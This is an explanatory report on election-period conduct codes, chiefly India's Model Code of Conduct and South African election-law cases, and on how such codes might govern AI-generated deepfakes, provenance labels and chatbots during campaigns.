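# Election-period conduct codes and the governance of AI in campaigns

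## What is an election-period conduct code, and how could one apply to AI?

A conduct code is a set of rules on how parties, candidates, officials or media must behave during an election. Some codes have the force of law, while others depend on the agreement of the parties or the standing of the election authority, the public body that runs or supervises the vote. Many apply only for an election period, taking effect at a defined event, often the announcement of the election, and lapsing when the process ends.

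The best-known example is India's Model Code of Conduct, which the Election Commission of India (ECI) issues and enforces. On 16 March 2024, the ECI announced the dates of the national election and brought the code into force "with immediate effect" in a letter to the central and state governments, *Application of Model Code of Conduct* (2024). From then on, ministers could not combine official visits with campaigning, promise new grants, or advertise the government's achievements at public expense. The ECI's press note *Commission dedicates violence-free polls to the Father of the Nation* (2024) lifted the code on 6 June, almost twelve weeks later, except in a few constituencies where elections to state upper houses were still pending.

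Political parties can agree a code among themselves, as Namibia's did in 1989 before the independence elections. A code can also be written into law, as the United Nations did in Cambodia's electoral law in 1992, or set by the election authority. International IDEA's *Code of Conduct for Political Parties Campaigning in Democratic Elections* (1999), a model text from an intergovernmental institute in Stockholm, draws on the codes of fifteen countries. The ACE Project's *Codes of Conduct*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of election practice, treats agreement between parties as the defining feature and questions whether rules enacted by a parliament still count as codes of conduct. A wider definition that includes enacted rules is more useful for AI, because some of the rules that now govern AI-made content in campaigns are statutes.

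### Why the rules are temporary

A government seeking re-election has advantages its opponents lack, such as aircraft, an advertising budget and the power to hand out money. Much of the ECI's letter lists them, down to helipads, which the party in power must share with other parties on the same terms. Such rules only make sense for a limited time, because a government needs to announce grants to govern, but it can usually delay one for some weeks.

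Time is another reason. India's Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, told a parliamentary committee that authorities must address violations "within days or even hours", according to ThePrint's *Legal codification of model code will hamper its enforcement* (2025). A court that rules on a false claim six months after the vote can punish whoever made it, but it cannot undo the claim's effect without annulling the election. The Commission used this point to argue against turning the MCC into a statute. Under a statute, breaches would trigger formal proceedings, and the fixed text would be hard to adapt to new problems such as deepfakes.

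The need for speed does not settle whether a code should be law. The Venice Commission's *Interpretative Declaration of the Code of Good Practice in Electoral Matters* (2024) also calls for an enforcer that can "act speedily". But the Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also wants the enforcer to be independent, every restriction on free expression to have a basis in law, and sanctions to be open to effective appeal. An authority that acts quickly without a statute has wide discretion, so its impartiality matters a great deal.

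Limits on speech are the hardest to defend. The leading European case is *Bowman v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 1998 (available on BAILII). Mrs Bowman had distributed leaflets in Halifax about three candidates' views and voting records on abortion. British law barred people outside a candidate's campaign from spending more than five pounds to promote or oppose that candidate in the four to six weeks before a general election. Prosecutors charged her, but a court acquitted her on a technical ground.

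The Court accepted that states may restrict speech before a vote in ways that "would not usually be acceptable", so that voters can choose freely. It still found, by fourteen votes to six, that Britain had violated Mrs Bowman's freedom of expression. The five-pound spending limit was in practice a total barrier, while newspapers could back whom they liked and parties could advertise nationally. The restriction was short, and she could have campaigned freely at any other time, but that did not justify it, because it applied in the weeks when voters were thinking about their choice.

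That reasoning is awkward for any temporary rule on political speech, because the time limit makes the restriction smaller but applies it when the speech matters most. Much depends on what the rule restricts. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 3 of Protocol No. 1* (2025) discusses, alongside Bowman, a Greek case about a ban that kept voters from receiving opinion poll results in the two weeks before an election. The Court held that the ban did not affect voters directly enough for them to bring a complaint.

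States may also have a duty to act. In *Case of Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), which concerned Russian interference, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to free elections might require states to take protective measures if there was a real risk that a hostile state's interference would destroy the substance of that right.

### Six features for comparing codes

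International IDEA advises parties negotiating a code to decide whom it binds, for what period, and with what sanctions. Those questions, along with three more, can also be used to describe an Indian code, a state law on deepfakes or a company's promise.

1. Whom the rules bind. A party code binds at least the parties that negotiate it and, through them, their leaders, candidates and members. International IDEA also expects parties to answer, within reason, for their supporters. India's code reaches ministers as well, and other codes reach broadcasters.
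2. What starts them. The trigger may be the announcement of the vote, as in India, or the legal opening of the campaign, or a fixed number of days before polling.
3. How long they last. International IDEA recommends the whole span from the start of campaigning to the announcement of certified results. A silence period is far shorter: it is the last day or days before voting ends, when the rules restrict campaigning or election coverage.
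4. What conduct they cover. Violence, intimidation, campaign methods and the abuse of power by strong parties are the usual matter. The nearest that International IDEA's text of 1999 comes to a rule on fakes is a ban on imitating another party's symbols.
5. Who monitors that conduct. It may be the election authority, a media regulator, the courts, or the parties watching one another. Most codes provide for regular meetings, according to the ACE Project, but give the election authority no power to interpret or enforce the text.
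6. What the penalty is. International IDEA regards public exposure as the minimum. Where a code is mandatory, a breach can cost a candidate the right to stand, as the ACE Project explains in its comparison of voluntary and mandatory codes. Mrs Bowman's offence carried up to a year in prison and up to five years' disqualification from voting and from public office.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that no regulator or court can enforce. The main example in this field is the accord that technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Such a promise can describe the conduct in detail without specifying who will monitor it or what the penalty is for breaking it.

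### How AI content reaches voters

Synthetic content means images, audio, video or text that AI has made or substantially altered. The American standards agency NIST uses a similar definition in its 2024 report on the subject. NIST took the wording from President Biden's executive order on AI, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*.

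A deepfake is realistic synthetic content that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. The European Commission's definition for the EU's AI Act also covers objects, places and events, so a fabricated video of a burning polling station would count. The Venice Commission's definition of a political deepfake is based on deception and the aim of influencing an election or impairing voters' informed choice, and it says states should prohibit and punish such content. Enforcers can see whether a clip resembles a candidate by watching it, but they need evidence from outside the clip to establish its purpose.

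Suppose someone uses a voice generator to forge a recording in which a candidate withdraws from the race. The generator comes from an AI provider, a company that builds an AI model or offers it to the public. A campaigner or any other user posts the recording on a platform, a service that distributes what its users post, and voters hear it there. NIST's report, as summarized by the legal information service DataGuidance, divides this path into creation, publication and consumption, and a different actor has control at each stage.

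The AI provider acts first. It can refuse to clone the candidate's voice, mark the file as AI-made, or close the user's account. It sees the request but usually not what happens to the file. If it releases the model for download, it loses most of that control, since anyone can run the model on their own machine.

The user decides whether to make, publish and label the recording, and is the only one who knows from the start what it is for. Under EU law, professional users are called "deployers" and must disclose deepfakes. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the labels that companies promise to use under an accompanying code. People must notice these labels at once, and they normally sit inside the content itself, but a person who forges a withdrawal speech will not add one.

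The platform can label the recording, show it to fewer people or remove it, and some rules set a takedown deadline by which it must remove flagged content. It often can't tell how the file was made unless the file carries a mark or somebody reports it. The voter comes last and can doubt the recording or look for a denial, though there may be no time for either in the final hours of a campaign.

When a voter asks a chatbot where to vote or what a candidate stands for, the provider's own product answers, with no campaigner or platform in between. The Venice Commission therefore counts chatbots among the "internet intermediaries", alongside search engines and social media, and holds that equality of opportunity between candidates extends to their services. Of the roles an AI provider can play in an election, this one is closest to a broadcaster's.

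Providers can mark a file with provenance data, which is a watermark or signed metadata that records where the file came from and whether AI made it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), no single marking technique is enough for most content that can spread online, free-form text cannot carry metadata, and watermarks are less reliable in shorter text. Users can also remove metadata, which is why the code requires providers to forbid this in their terms, as IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out. A missing mark does not show that a file was made without AI, because the tool may never have added one.

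Companies choose whether to sign this European code, but it differs from the voluntary commitments described above because it helps them meet legal duties. By the European Commission's count, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The duties have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not an election is near.

### Codes for parties, and companies that are not parties

Conduct codes depend heavily on parties, candidates and election officials knowing one another. International IDEA's model text obliges parties to keep in contact during the campaign and to sit on a committee with candidates and election officials. According to a later International IDEA guide for facilitators, a voluntary code is more likely to achieve its goals when it grows out of dialogue with the parties. The parties will face the same authority at the next election, and each has rivals who are glad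 to report its breaches. Exposure hurts a party because voters hear of the breach shortly before they vote. Broadcasters do not stand for election, but they commonly hold a licence that they could lose.

Conduct codes already cover some of parties' online activity. International IDEA's *Codes of Conduct on the Rise* (2024), written before that year's European Parliament elections, drew lessons from a Dutch code on the transparency of online political advertising. But the paper is still about self-regulation by parties, which can make promises only for themselves and their people.

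AI providers differ from parties and broadcasters in ways that mostly make a conduct code less likely to work. There are few leading providers, which helps, because an election authority could meet with all of them at once. But these companies serve voters in many countries, most of which are not where they have their headquarters or their main legal exposure. An election authority cannot disqualify them, and voters cannot vote them out. A company that breaks its commitments during one country's campaign may never deal with that country's authority again. It is therefore unclear whether rules made for parties and broadcasters, which an authority knows and deals with repeatedly, can work on companies that are mostly beyond its reach.

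## How does India's Model Code of Conduct work, and how well is it enforced?

India's code developed through decades of dealings between election authorities and political parties, a history that authorities lack with AI companies. Before Kerala's 1960 state election, the administration in Trivandrum, the state capital, called in the parties to agree on a list of dos and don'ts, according to ThePrint. Ahead of the 1962 national election, the Election Commission of India (ECI) sent the text to all recognised parties and asked state governments to urge them to accept it. They generally did, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Electoral Reforms* (2013), a parliamentary committee's review of the code. In the 1980s, the code gained a section on the party in power. In 1991, the ECI consolidated the text and began insisting on strict compliance.

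Because the code is strict, its starting date was disputed. The ECI announces an election schedule some weeks before the President or a state governor issues the notification that legally begins the election, and it applied the code from the announcement. In *Harbans Singh Jalal, Ex-Mla vs Union Of India* (1997), the Punjab-Haryana High Court considered whether the code could control a government's activities between the two dates. The central government took the judgment to the Supreme Court, which disposed of the case by taking note of an agreement between the ECI and the government, so the starting date rests on a deal between the code's enforcer and a government it regulates. Under the agreement, the code would apply from the announcement, which would ordinarily come no more than three weeks before the notification.

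State governments have complained about how long the code stays in force. The Rajya Sabha committee heard that when several states voted together in three or four phases, the code could apply for more than ninety days and stall development work. It recommended starting the code at the notification rather than the announcement. The ECI did not adopt this, and in 2024 the code again began with the announcement.

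### What the code covers

The code, reproduced in the ECI's *Compendium of Instructions On Model Code of Conduct* (2024), has eight parts. Much of it concerns public order. Parties must tell the police in advance where they will hold a meeting, keep processions to the right of the road, and carry no effigies of opponents. The slips they give voters on polling day must be plain white, without a party name or symbol. Short parts cover who may enter a polling booth and the observers to whom candidates can complain. The ECI added the last part, on manifestos, because the Supreme Court, concerned about promised giveaways, told it in 2013 to write guidelines on the subject.

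The rules on campaign speech take up only a few sentences in Part I. No party or candidate may aggravate differences between castes, religions or language groups, or appeal to caste or communal feeling for votes. They may criticize rivals only on their policies and public record, and parties must avoid attacks based on "unverified allegations or distortion". Most disputes about top politicians arise under these sentences, which leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

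Part VII, on the party in power, is far more specific. Besides the limits on official visits, grants and publicity described earlier, it bars ministers from laying foundation stones, promising roads or drinking water, paying out money from their discretionary funds, or making ad hoc appointments that could influence voters. Ministers must share government guest houses with other parties, and they may enter a polling station only as a voter, a candidate or an authorised agent.

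The ECI can widen these rules by letter, without a vote in any legislature. On 9 November 2026, months before state elections due in 2027, it wrote to officials in Goa, Manipur, Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand. According to The Hitavada's *MCC rules now applicable to retd Govt officials engaged by States* (2026), the ECI had received complaints that retired officials rehired by state governments were summoning election staff to meetings. The letter applied the restrictions on serving officials to these rehired officials too.

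### Where the ECI's power comes from

The code is not in any Act of Parliament. In *ECI states position on enforcement of MCC during first month* (2024), the ECI described it as a framework "without legal backing in strict sense". The Supreme Court has treated such codes as guidelines or conventions, according to *Violations of the Model Code of Conduct in India*, CaseMine's analysis of the case law. A criminal provision that applies to people who are "legally bound" to do something does not cover a politician who has only broken the code.

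The authority of the Election Commission of India (ECI) comes from Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it the superintendence, direction and control of elections. In *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978) and later cases, the Supreme Court read the article as a reserve power that lets the ECI act where the election statutes are silent, but not legislate. This leaves the ECI wide room to issue directions that it expects people to obey.

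The most recent test of that area concerned the Delhi Metro, where the ECI bans political advertisements while the code is in force. Companies that had bought the advertising rights sued, and two Delhi High Court judges upheld the ban in *M/S EG Communications Pvt Ltd & Ors versus Election Commission of India* (2026). They held that the ECI's directions under Article 324 are binding, as RawLaw's *Delhi Metro Cannot Be Used for Political Ads During Model Code* explains. They also held that because the ban was temporary, it was not a "total restriction" on the companies' business and did not violate free speech, according to The Pioneer's *Ban on political advt in Delhi Metro during MCC valid*. The judgment is good authority for binding companies that are not parties to the code, at least where they sell space on public property.

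The ECI has a harsher power under paragraph 16A of the Symbols Order, the 1968 instrument it uses to allot ballot symbols to parties. It added the paragraph on its own initiative on 18 February 1994. Paragraph 16A lets the ECI suspend or withdraw a party's recognition as a national or state party for breaking the code, after giving the party a chance to defend itself. The party would remain registered but lose its reserved symbol, which the Rajya Sabha committee thought would make it "almost dysfunctional". The Supreme Court allows the ECI to deregister a party only on three narrow grounds. The ECI's trainers still present paragraph 16A as a power the ECI can use, for example in *The Model Code of Conduct* (Saritha, 2025), a set of slides for election staff.

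Many breaches of the code are also crimes or grounds for overturning a result, so the ECI can rely on ordinary law to deal with them. In *Moral or Model Code of Conduct*, the lawyer Vikramaditya Jha matches the code's clauses to the corresponding statutes. Bribing or intimidating voters is an offence, and so is canvassing within 100 metres of a polling station. Appealing to religion for votes can be both an electoral offence and a "corrupt practice", for which a court can annul the winner's election. The overlap is largest in the first four parts of the code. Much less law backs the limits on the party in power, which only a conduct code could supply.

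The courts mostly stay out until voting is over. Article 329(b) of the Constitution allows challenges to an election only through a petition after the result. The Supreme Court held in *Ashok Kumar* (2000) that judges may step in earlier only where that helps the election proceed. This leaves little immediate recourse for a politician whom the ECI punishes mid-campaign, or for a rival who thinks the ECI should have punished someone but didn't.

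### Silence and pre-certification

The best-known media rule is statutory. Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act 1951 bans election meetings and televised election matter in a polling area during the 48 hours before voting is due to close. Breaching this silence period is an offence whether or not anyone invokes the code.

Voting in phases weakens the silence-period rule. The 2024 election ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, so voters in one state's silence period could still watch coverage of party leaders' speeches in another state.

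Pre-certification comes from an April 2004 Supreme Court order, which requires officials to approve political advertisements before television channels and cable networks carry them. According to CaseMine's summary of the order, registered parties and candidates must apply at least three days before the broadcast, and everyone else at least seven days before. Applicants submit the advertisement electronically, declare what it cost to make and air, and state under oath who is paying for it. Officials can approve it, require changes or refuse it, and a state-level committee hears grievances. The authorities can seize the equipment of a broadcaster that disobeys. In 2024 the Aam Aadmi Party, which then governed Delhi, complained about the handling of a campaign song, and the ECI told its Delhi office to re-examine and clear it.

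This regime is demanding, and it works because there are few channels, and authorities can locate each one and seize its equipment. The ECI has since used the same reserve power under Article 324 to issue directions to platforms, including a three-hour limit for acting on unlawful AI content, which it restated in *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026).

### The ladder of sanctions

The ECI's notes from the 2024 election include an example of almost every step it can take. Most of the examples below come from *Commission's second Suo motu report on two month's enforcement of MCC*, published on 14 May 2024, when four of the seven phases of voting were complete.

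1. Notice. The ECI writes to a politician, describes the alleged breach and asks for a reply. It did this to Dilip Ghosh of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) over remarks about Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, and to two politicians of the opposition Congress party over remarks about two women in the BJP.
2. Censure. In Andhra Pradesh the ECI censured the leaders of both main rival parties. One had made unverified allegations. The other, N. Chandrababu Naidu, had called his opponent a "psycho", and a disability rights group complained.
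3. Campaign ban. The ECI barred the president of the Bharat Rashtra Samithi, a party in Telangana, from meetings, processions, interviews and statements in the media for 48 hours, because of what he had said to the press.
4. Police case. At a rally in West Bengal, a state legislator from Banerjee's party threatened local voters with consequences once the central security forces had left. The ECI ordered a first information report, the document that opens a police investigation.
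5. Transfer or removal of officials. The ECI removed the police chiefs of West Bengal and Andhra Pradesh. It also took the top aides of six chief ministers out of posts in which they held charge of home or general administration departments as well.
6. Withdrawal of recognition. None of the actions in the 2024 notes goes this far. Vardhan, in *Election Commission's model code*, points out that using paragraph 16A in mid-campaign would start long legal proceedings, which the election timetable cannot accommodate. It could also remove a major party from the voters' choice.

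The Election Commission of India has also taken measures outside its graduated scale of sanctions. After the alleged capture of a polling booth in Gujarat in 2024, it ordered a fresh vote and suspended the polling and police teams. In 2003 it made Punjab's chief minister repay the cost of a state aircraft flight he had used for campaigning.

The transfers are probably the strongest of these powers in practice. Officials on election duty answer to the ECI by law, so it can move them without anyone's consent, and a police chief who has been moved can no longer use his post to favour the government that appointed him. The ECI has much less leverage over politicians. Jha, writing during the 2019 campaign, said real punishments were rare and did not deter. He cites the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, who called the Indian army Modi's army and was advised to be "more careful".

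The ECI may also be relying less on its milder penalties. The Times of India's *No notices for code violations, EC now goes for FIRs straight* (April 2026) reports that since the 2025 Bihar election the ECI has tended to open police cases for conduct that once drew a warning or a short campaign ban. When the report came out, the ECI had issued no notices in that spring's state elections. It issued one to the president of Congress on about 22 April.

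### What the 2024 figures measure

In 2024 the ECI publicised its enforcement more than it had before, partly to answer what it called "misgivings and insinuations". It released enforcement figures after one month and again after two.

| Complaints by | Filed by 16 April | Acted on | Share | Filed by 14 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 59 | 51 | 86% | about 170 |
| BJP | 51 | 38 | 75% | about 95 |
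| Others | 90 | 80 | 89% | about 160 |
| Total | about 200 | 169 | 85% | about 425 |

By 14 May the ECI had dealt with 400 of the 425 complaints it classed as major, a total that excludes complaints about canvassing and requests for clarification. It counted a complaint as dealt with if it had taken action "or matter disposed", which includes complaints that led to nothing. The 2019 figures are more informative. Madhyamam's *Decision taken on 43 of 49 model code complaints* reports that in that election the ECI found a violation in 28 of the 43 complaints it had decided.

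The much larger number comes from cVIGIL, a phone app through which any citizen can report a breach. The ECI's *Citizens join big time with EC to check electoral malpractices* (2024) explains that the user opens the camera in the app, which records the location, and submits a photo, video or sound recording. The report goes to a district control room, which sends a flying squad, a mobile team of officials. A 100-minute countdown begins, and the user receives a number to track the case, though users can also report anonymously.

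By 14 May the ECI had received 422,432 citizen complaints through the app and its portal. It reported acting on 99.9% of them and resolving 88.7% in under 100 minutes. *More than 400 Major MCC Related Complaints Filed by Political Parties* (2024), a review by the Indian data journalism site Factly, gives just over 142,000 complaints for the whole 2019 election, so use of the app had roughly tripled.

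The ECI resolved complaints more slowly as the campaign went on. After the first month it had reported 268,080 complaints, 92% of them resolved within the time limit. If it calculated both percentages in the same way, the share for the second month alone was about 83%. That is still fast for a public authority in a country of India's size, and the performance has held up since. In the Delhi state election of early 2025, the average response took 36 minutes, according to *CVigil App Delivers Outstanding Results in Delhi Election 2025* (Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi, 2025). Of the 5,920 complaints in that election, squads found 5,216 correct and 696 untrue, so a resolved complaint does not always mean that a breach was corrected.

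People mostly report physical violations. The ECI lists loudspeakers used too late or too loudly, banners and posters put up without permission, too many vehicles, defaced property, campaigning in the banned period, displays of firearms, and gifts to voters. The system's main strengths are locating a violation and getting a squad there quickly, which helps when the squad can take down a poster but is of no use against a speech that millions have already watched or a message moving between private chat groups. It is also impossible to tell from the figures how many breaches went unreported, or whether an offender put a poster back up the next day.

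### Complaints against the most powerful

At a rally in Banswara, Rajasthan, on 21 April 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi described an earlier Congress government as giving Muslims the first claim on the country's assets. He then told the crowd that Congress would take people's wealth and distribute it to "infiltrators" and "those who have more children". Congress and two communist parties complained under the code's clause against aggravating religious differences.

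The ECI issued its notice on 25 April. It went to the BJP's president, J. P. Nadda, and did not name Modi, according to The Quint's *27 Cases, 1 Notice, No Action*. The same day, the president of Congress received a notice about speeches by Rahul Gandhi, the party's best-known campaigner. Both parties had until 11 a.m. on 29 April to respond, according to JURIST's *India election commission issues notice to two largest political parties* (2024). Banswara voted on 26 April, three days before that deadline.

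By 14 May both parties had replied and the matter was still "under examination". The outcome was a set of directions that the ECI sent to the two party presidents on 22 May, a month after the speech, when five of the seven phases of voting were over. Neither Modi nor Gandhi had received a censure or a campaign ban. By contrast, the ECI had barred the president of the Bharat Rashtra Samithi from campaigning for two days over remarks at a press meeting.

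The ECI presented the letters to party presidents as a deliberate change of method. In an advisory of 1 March 2024, it had asked parties to keep their star campaigners, the leading speakers whom each party lists with the ECI, within the code. It would now hold parties responsible as well as the speakers, because it said parties had the "prime responsibility to rein in" their speakers. This makes some sense because a party can be held responsible for a pattern of speeches by several people. But it also let the ECI avoid saying whether the Prime Minister had broken the code.

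During the 2019 election the ECI decided such complaints directly. It cleared Modi and Amit Shah, then the BJP's president, of a series of alleged breaches, though Ashok Lavasa, one of the three commissioners, dissented in several of the cases. Asked about the dissent, a deputy commissioner said that the commissioners try to be unanimous and otherwise go by the majority, Madhyamam reports. The published orders did not include Lavasa's reasons. Sushmita Dev, a Congress member of parliament, petitioned the Supreme Court, alleging that inaction on complaints against the two men amounted to "invidious discrimination".

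The ECI has faced accusations of partiality ever since. The Quint counted 27 complaints that opposition parties had filed against Modi since 2019 and found no concrete action on any of them. Twelve alleged communal speech, and eight alleged the use of the armed forces to seek votes. Over the same years, the ECI barred the Congress politician Navjot Singh Sidhu from campaigning for 72 hours for urging Muslim voters not to let another party divide them. It also sent notices to Gandhi and to Arvind Kejriwal, the leader of the Aam Aadmi Party, over attacks on Modi.

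A count of complaints cannot prove bias, since a rival can file as many as it likes and some will be weak. But the ECI dismissed one of the 27 complaints without addressing its substance. In March 2019, with the code in force, Modi announced a successful anti-satellite missile test in an address to the nation. The communist leader Sitaram Yechury objected that a candidate was using the Prime Minister's office to claim credit. An ECI committee considered only whether Modi had misused the official broadcasters, decided that he had not, and left Yechury's wider objection unanswered.

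The ECI says it treats everyone alike, "irrespective of status and influence". Its first-month figures give this some support, since it acted on a smaller share of the BJP's complaints than of anyone else's. It opened a police case against a BJP minister, Shobha Karandlaje, over her claims about a bombing. It also told the central government to stop sending WhatsApp messages that promoted its own programme, and several of the six states whose chief ministers lost their aides had BJP governments. This evidence does not resolve the complaint about how the ECI treats the most senior politicians, because the figures classify cases by who complained, not by who was accused. When a journalist raised the charge in March 2024, Rajiv Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, was more candid. He called the code a "moral censor" and said that the ECI had not always acted even where it found a violation,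 though he promised to act against any star campaigner, however prominent.

The way election commissioners are appointed also adds to the suspicion. The Supreme Court had ordered that the Prime Minister, the opposition leader and the Chief Justice choose them. In December 2023 Parliament replaced the Chief Justice with a minister nominated by the Prime Minister, so the government has two of the three votes.

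The same dispute returned in the 2026 state elections. News On AIR's *ECI issues show cause notice to Congress President Mallikarjun Kharge* (2026) reports that the ECI gave Kharge, the president of Congress, 24 hours to explain remarks about Modi. It had given the parties four days in 2024. According to Bhatnagar's *Congress Alleges Bias In ECI Notice To Mallikarjun Kharge* (2026), Congress asked for a week and accused the ECI of acting on the BJP's complaints while ignoring those against Modi and Shah. A communist member of parliament also asked the ECI to act on another prime-ministerial address to the nation, this one on 18 April. Silence would risk "signalling institutional complicity", he wrote in a letter quoted in The Wire's *CPI MP Writes to Chief Election Commissioner on MCC Violations*.

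### Should the code become law?

Parliament came closest to enacting the code in 1990. A committee led by Law Minister Dinesh Goswami proposed making eleven items electoral offences, nearly all of them limits on the party in power, such as using official aircraft for campaigning or announcing grants. The government put all eleven into a bill that May. The bill went to a joint committee in January 1991 and Parliament later debated it, but the government withdrew it in June 1994, four months after the ECI gave itself paragraph 16A.

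The ECI at first wanted a statute but later came to oppose one, and Frontline (2009) complained that it had "performed a somersault". By 2013 the ECI held that the code worked well and should be left alone. A deputy commissioner compared the ECI to an umpire who shows a yellow card so that play can restart. The ECI conceded that statutory backing might make the code more binding, but argued that it would complicate the code's use during an election, because if every sanction could go to court, the trials would outlast the campaign. The Law Commission made much the same case in 2025, adding that codification might end up "whittling down the powers" of the ECI.

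Delays in Indian courts give that fear some basis. The Rajya Sabha committee noted that the five-year term can expire before a petition over a wrongly rejected nomination is decided. Between the Delhi Metro companies' appeal in January 2020 and the judgment in June 2026, Delhi voted in one national and two state elections.

Yet the committee recommended writing the code into the Representation of the People Act, along with the power to withdraw recognition. It reasoned that an authority that drafts the rules, assumes the power to punish and judges each case comes close to legislating, which Article 324 does not permit. Opponents replied that the proposal would give control of the code to the politicians it restrains. A statute would make the election process itself "a plaything for political parties", in the words of Governance Now's *Model code and misconduct*. This worry is serious because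 the governing party usually has the votes to amend an Act.

Experience with advertising rules weakens the argument that a statute would slow enforcement. The advertising ban stayed in place throughout the Metro litigation, so a long case did not stop enforcement. Pre-certification has had the force of a Supreme Court order since 2004, and officials still decide on advertisements within days. In the most important case of 2024, over the speeches of Modi and Gandhi, the ECI took four weeks to send two letters, even though it had all the flexibility that it says a statute would take away.

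As a middle course, CaseMine's analysis proposes putting the core duties into the Act with graded civil penalties, leaving the exhortations as conventions, and creating a fast appeal body for disputes. Civil penalties would answer the ECI's objection about criminal trials, and the appeal body would let a censured politician challenge the decision before the vote. But an appeal body can only review decisions the ECI makes, and the main complaint since 2019 has been about cases it did not decide or decided without publishing its reasons. To address that complaint, a statute would have to set a deadline for a reasoned ruling on every serious complaint, including those against the Prime Minister, and none of the proposals includes such a deadline.

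## How have other countries enforced time-limited rules on parties and media?

South Africa's Electoral Act of 1998 contains the conduct code as a schedule, and courts, not the election authority, decide who has broken it. India's Parliament has never written the country's own code into law. The United Kingdom relies on Ofcom, a regulator that licenses most of the broadcasters it supervises. France legally requires a short campaign silence before each vote and fines those who break it. All three differ from India, where the same body writes the code, judges complaints and chooses the penalty.

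### South Africa's code and its courts

South African parties must subscribe to the code before they can contest an election, and candidates must do so before they can go on a list. Section 99, as given in acts.co.za's *Electoral Act, 1998* (1998), makes the code binding from the notice that calls the election until the result is declared. Parliament added that period in 2021, so statute sets the starting date in South Africa, whereas India settled its starting date by a deal with the government.

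A breach is a crime that can bring up to ten years in prison, as Matshediso (2024) reported in a government newspaper before the last national election. Courts can also impose civil penalties under section 96 of the Act, including a formal warning, a fine of up to R200,000 (about $11,000), and a ban on rallies, advertising or the use of public media. They can reduce a party's vote count, disqualify a candidate or cancel a party's registration. Magistrates and the High Court share most of these powers, but only the Electoral Court, a specialist court with the rank of a High Court, may disqualify a candidate or deregister a party.

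South Africa's Electoral Commission (IEC) has much less power than India's, as a dispute in the 2019 campaign showed. The Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition party, said it had fired Patricia de Lille, a former mayor of Cape Town who had left to found a rival party called GOOD. The IEC ruled that the claim was false and told the DA to stop repeating it and to apologise publicly. The DA went to the Electoral Court, which set the decisions aside in *Democratic Alliance v Electoral Commission of South Africa and Others* (2019).

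The IEC appealed and lost again two years later. The Supreme Court of Appeal found in *Electoral Commission of South Africa v Democratic Alliance* (2021) that the DA had forced De Lille out, so the claim was not false. It also held that the IEC cannot find a breach or impose a sanction. The IEC can try to conciliate, and if that fails it must refer the dispute to the courts, according to DispatchLive's *Appeal court votes against IEC for its handling of DA-De Lille dispute* (2021). Leaving the judging to the courts answers one objection to India's arrangement, but the IEC must find lawyers and file papers before anyone can be sanctioned.

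### The text message about Nkandla

South Africa's leading case on false campaign claims arose from a text message that the Democratic Alliance (DA) sent on 20 March 2014, seven weeks before a national election. The day before, an official watchdog called the Public Protector had reported on public money spent on President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. The DA's message went to 1,593,682 phones in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, and said that the report "shows how Zuma stole your money to build his R246m home". Zuma's party, the African National Congress (ANC), sued. The Public Protector had found that public funds were misappropriated and that Zuma unduly benefited, but had not said that he stole anything.

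Section 89 of South Africa's Electoral Act forbids publishing "false information" with the intention of influencing an election. On 4 April 2014, fifteen days after the DA sent out a text message, the South Gauteng High Court dismissed the ANC's case against it in *African National Congress v Democratic Alliance and Another* (2014). The law firm Webber Wentzel's *Electoral Court says "no comment"* recounts that the court thought the message "not entirely accurate" but a fair comment. The Electoral Court reversed this, called the message a false statement of fact, and ordered the DA to text a retraction to the same numbers.

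South Africa's Constitutional Court then ruled for the DA by seven judges to three in *Democratic Alliance v African National Congress and Another* (2015). Five of the seven held that the ban covers only statements of fact. They treated the message as comment because it pointed readers to a public report and offered an interpretation of it. They thought the ban was aimed mainly at lies about the mechanics of voting, such as a false claim that a polling station has closed or a candidate has died. They left open whether it also covers factual lies about an opponent's record, which rivals can rebut during the campaign.

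The other two judges in the majority did not trust the distinction between fact and opinion as a test. A party could write "we think" in front of a false claim that polling stations will be closed, and the claim would mislead just as many people. They would instead ask whether a statement describes a "readily falsifiable state of affairs" and creates a real danger of misleading voters. A forged recording of a candidate withdrawing from the race would probably be prohibited under either test. A manipulated image that only exaggerates a politician's known failings would be much harder to stop.

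The heavy penalties shaped the ruling by giving the judges a reason to allow more speech. The five judges called the Act's provisions "very tough", and South African courts must read a penal rule narrowly wherever its meaning is in doubt. The judges also held that punishment requires fault, so a party that reasonably believed its claim should not be fined or banned. A court can still order a correction without proof of fault, which makes a retraction easier to obtain than a fine or a ban.

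### The penalties South African courts have imposed

The IEC sought the heaviest sanction during South Africa's 2024 election campaign. In March, Visvin Reddy, a candidate for the new uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, and Bonginkosi Khanyile, who led its youth wing, said on video that there would be no election if the courts kept the party off the ballot. Reddy spoke of anarchy and riots "like you've never seen". The clips drew 138,000 and 243,000 views. The IEC asked the Electoral Court to disqualify Reddy and fine both men the maximum.

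In *Electoral Commission v Reddy and Others* (2024), the Electoral Court found that Visvin Reddy and Bonginkosi Khanyile had broken the Act's ban on undue influence. It fined each man R150,000 but suspended the fines for five years, so neither pays unless he offends again. The judges wrote that disqualifying Reddy would promote accountability, but they did not disqualify him and gave no direct explanation. Seeletsa (2024) reported in *MK party’s Visvin Reddy, Bonginkosi Khanyile fined R150K over election ‘threats’* that Reddy was by then a member of parliament.

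The IEC caused much of the delay. It received the ANC's complaint on 18 March and its lawyers' investigation report on 26 March, but filed the case only on 25 April. The court heard it the day before the vote. The judges criticised the IEC for the delay and refused to award it costs.

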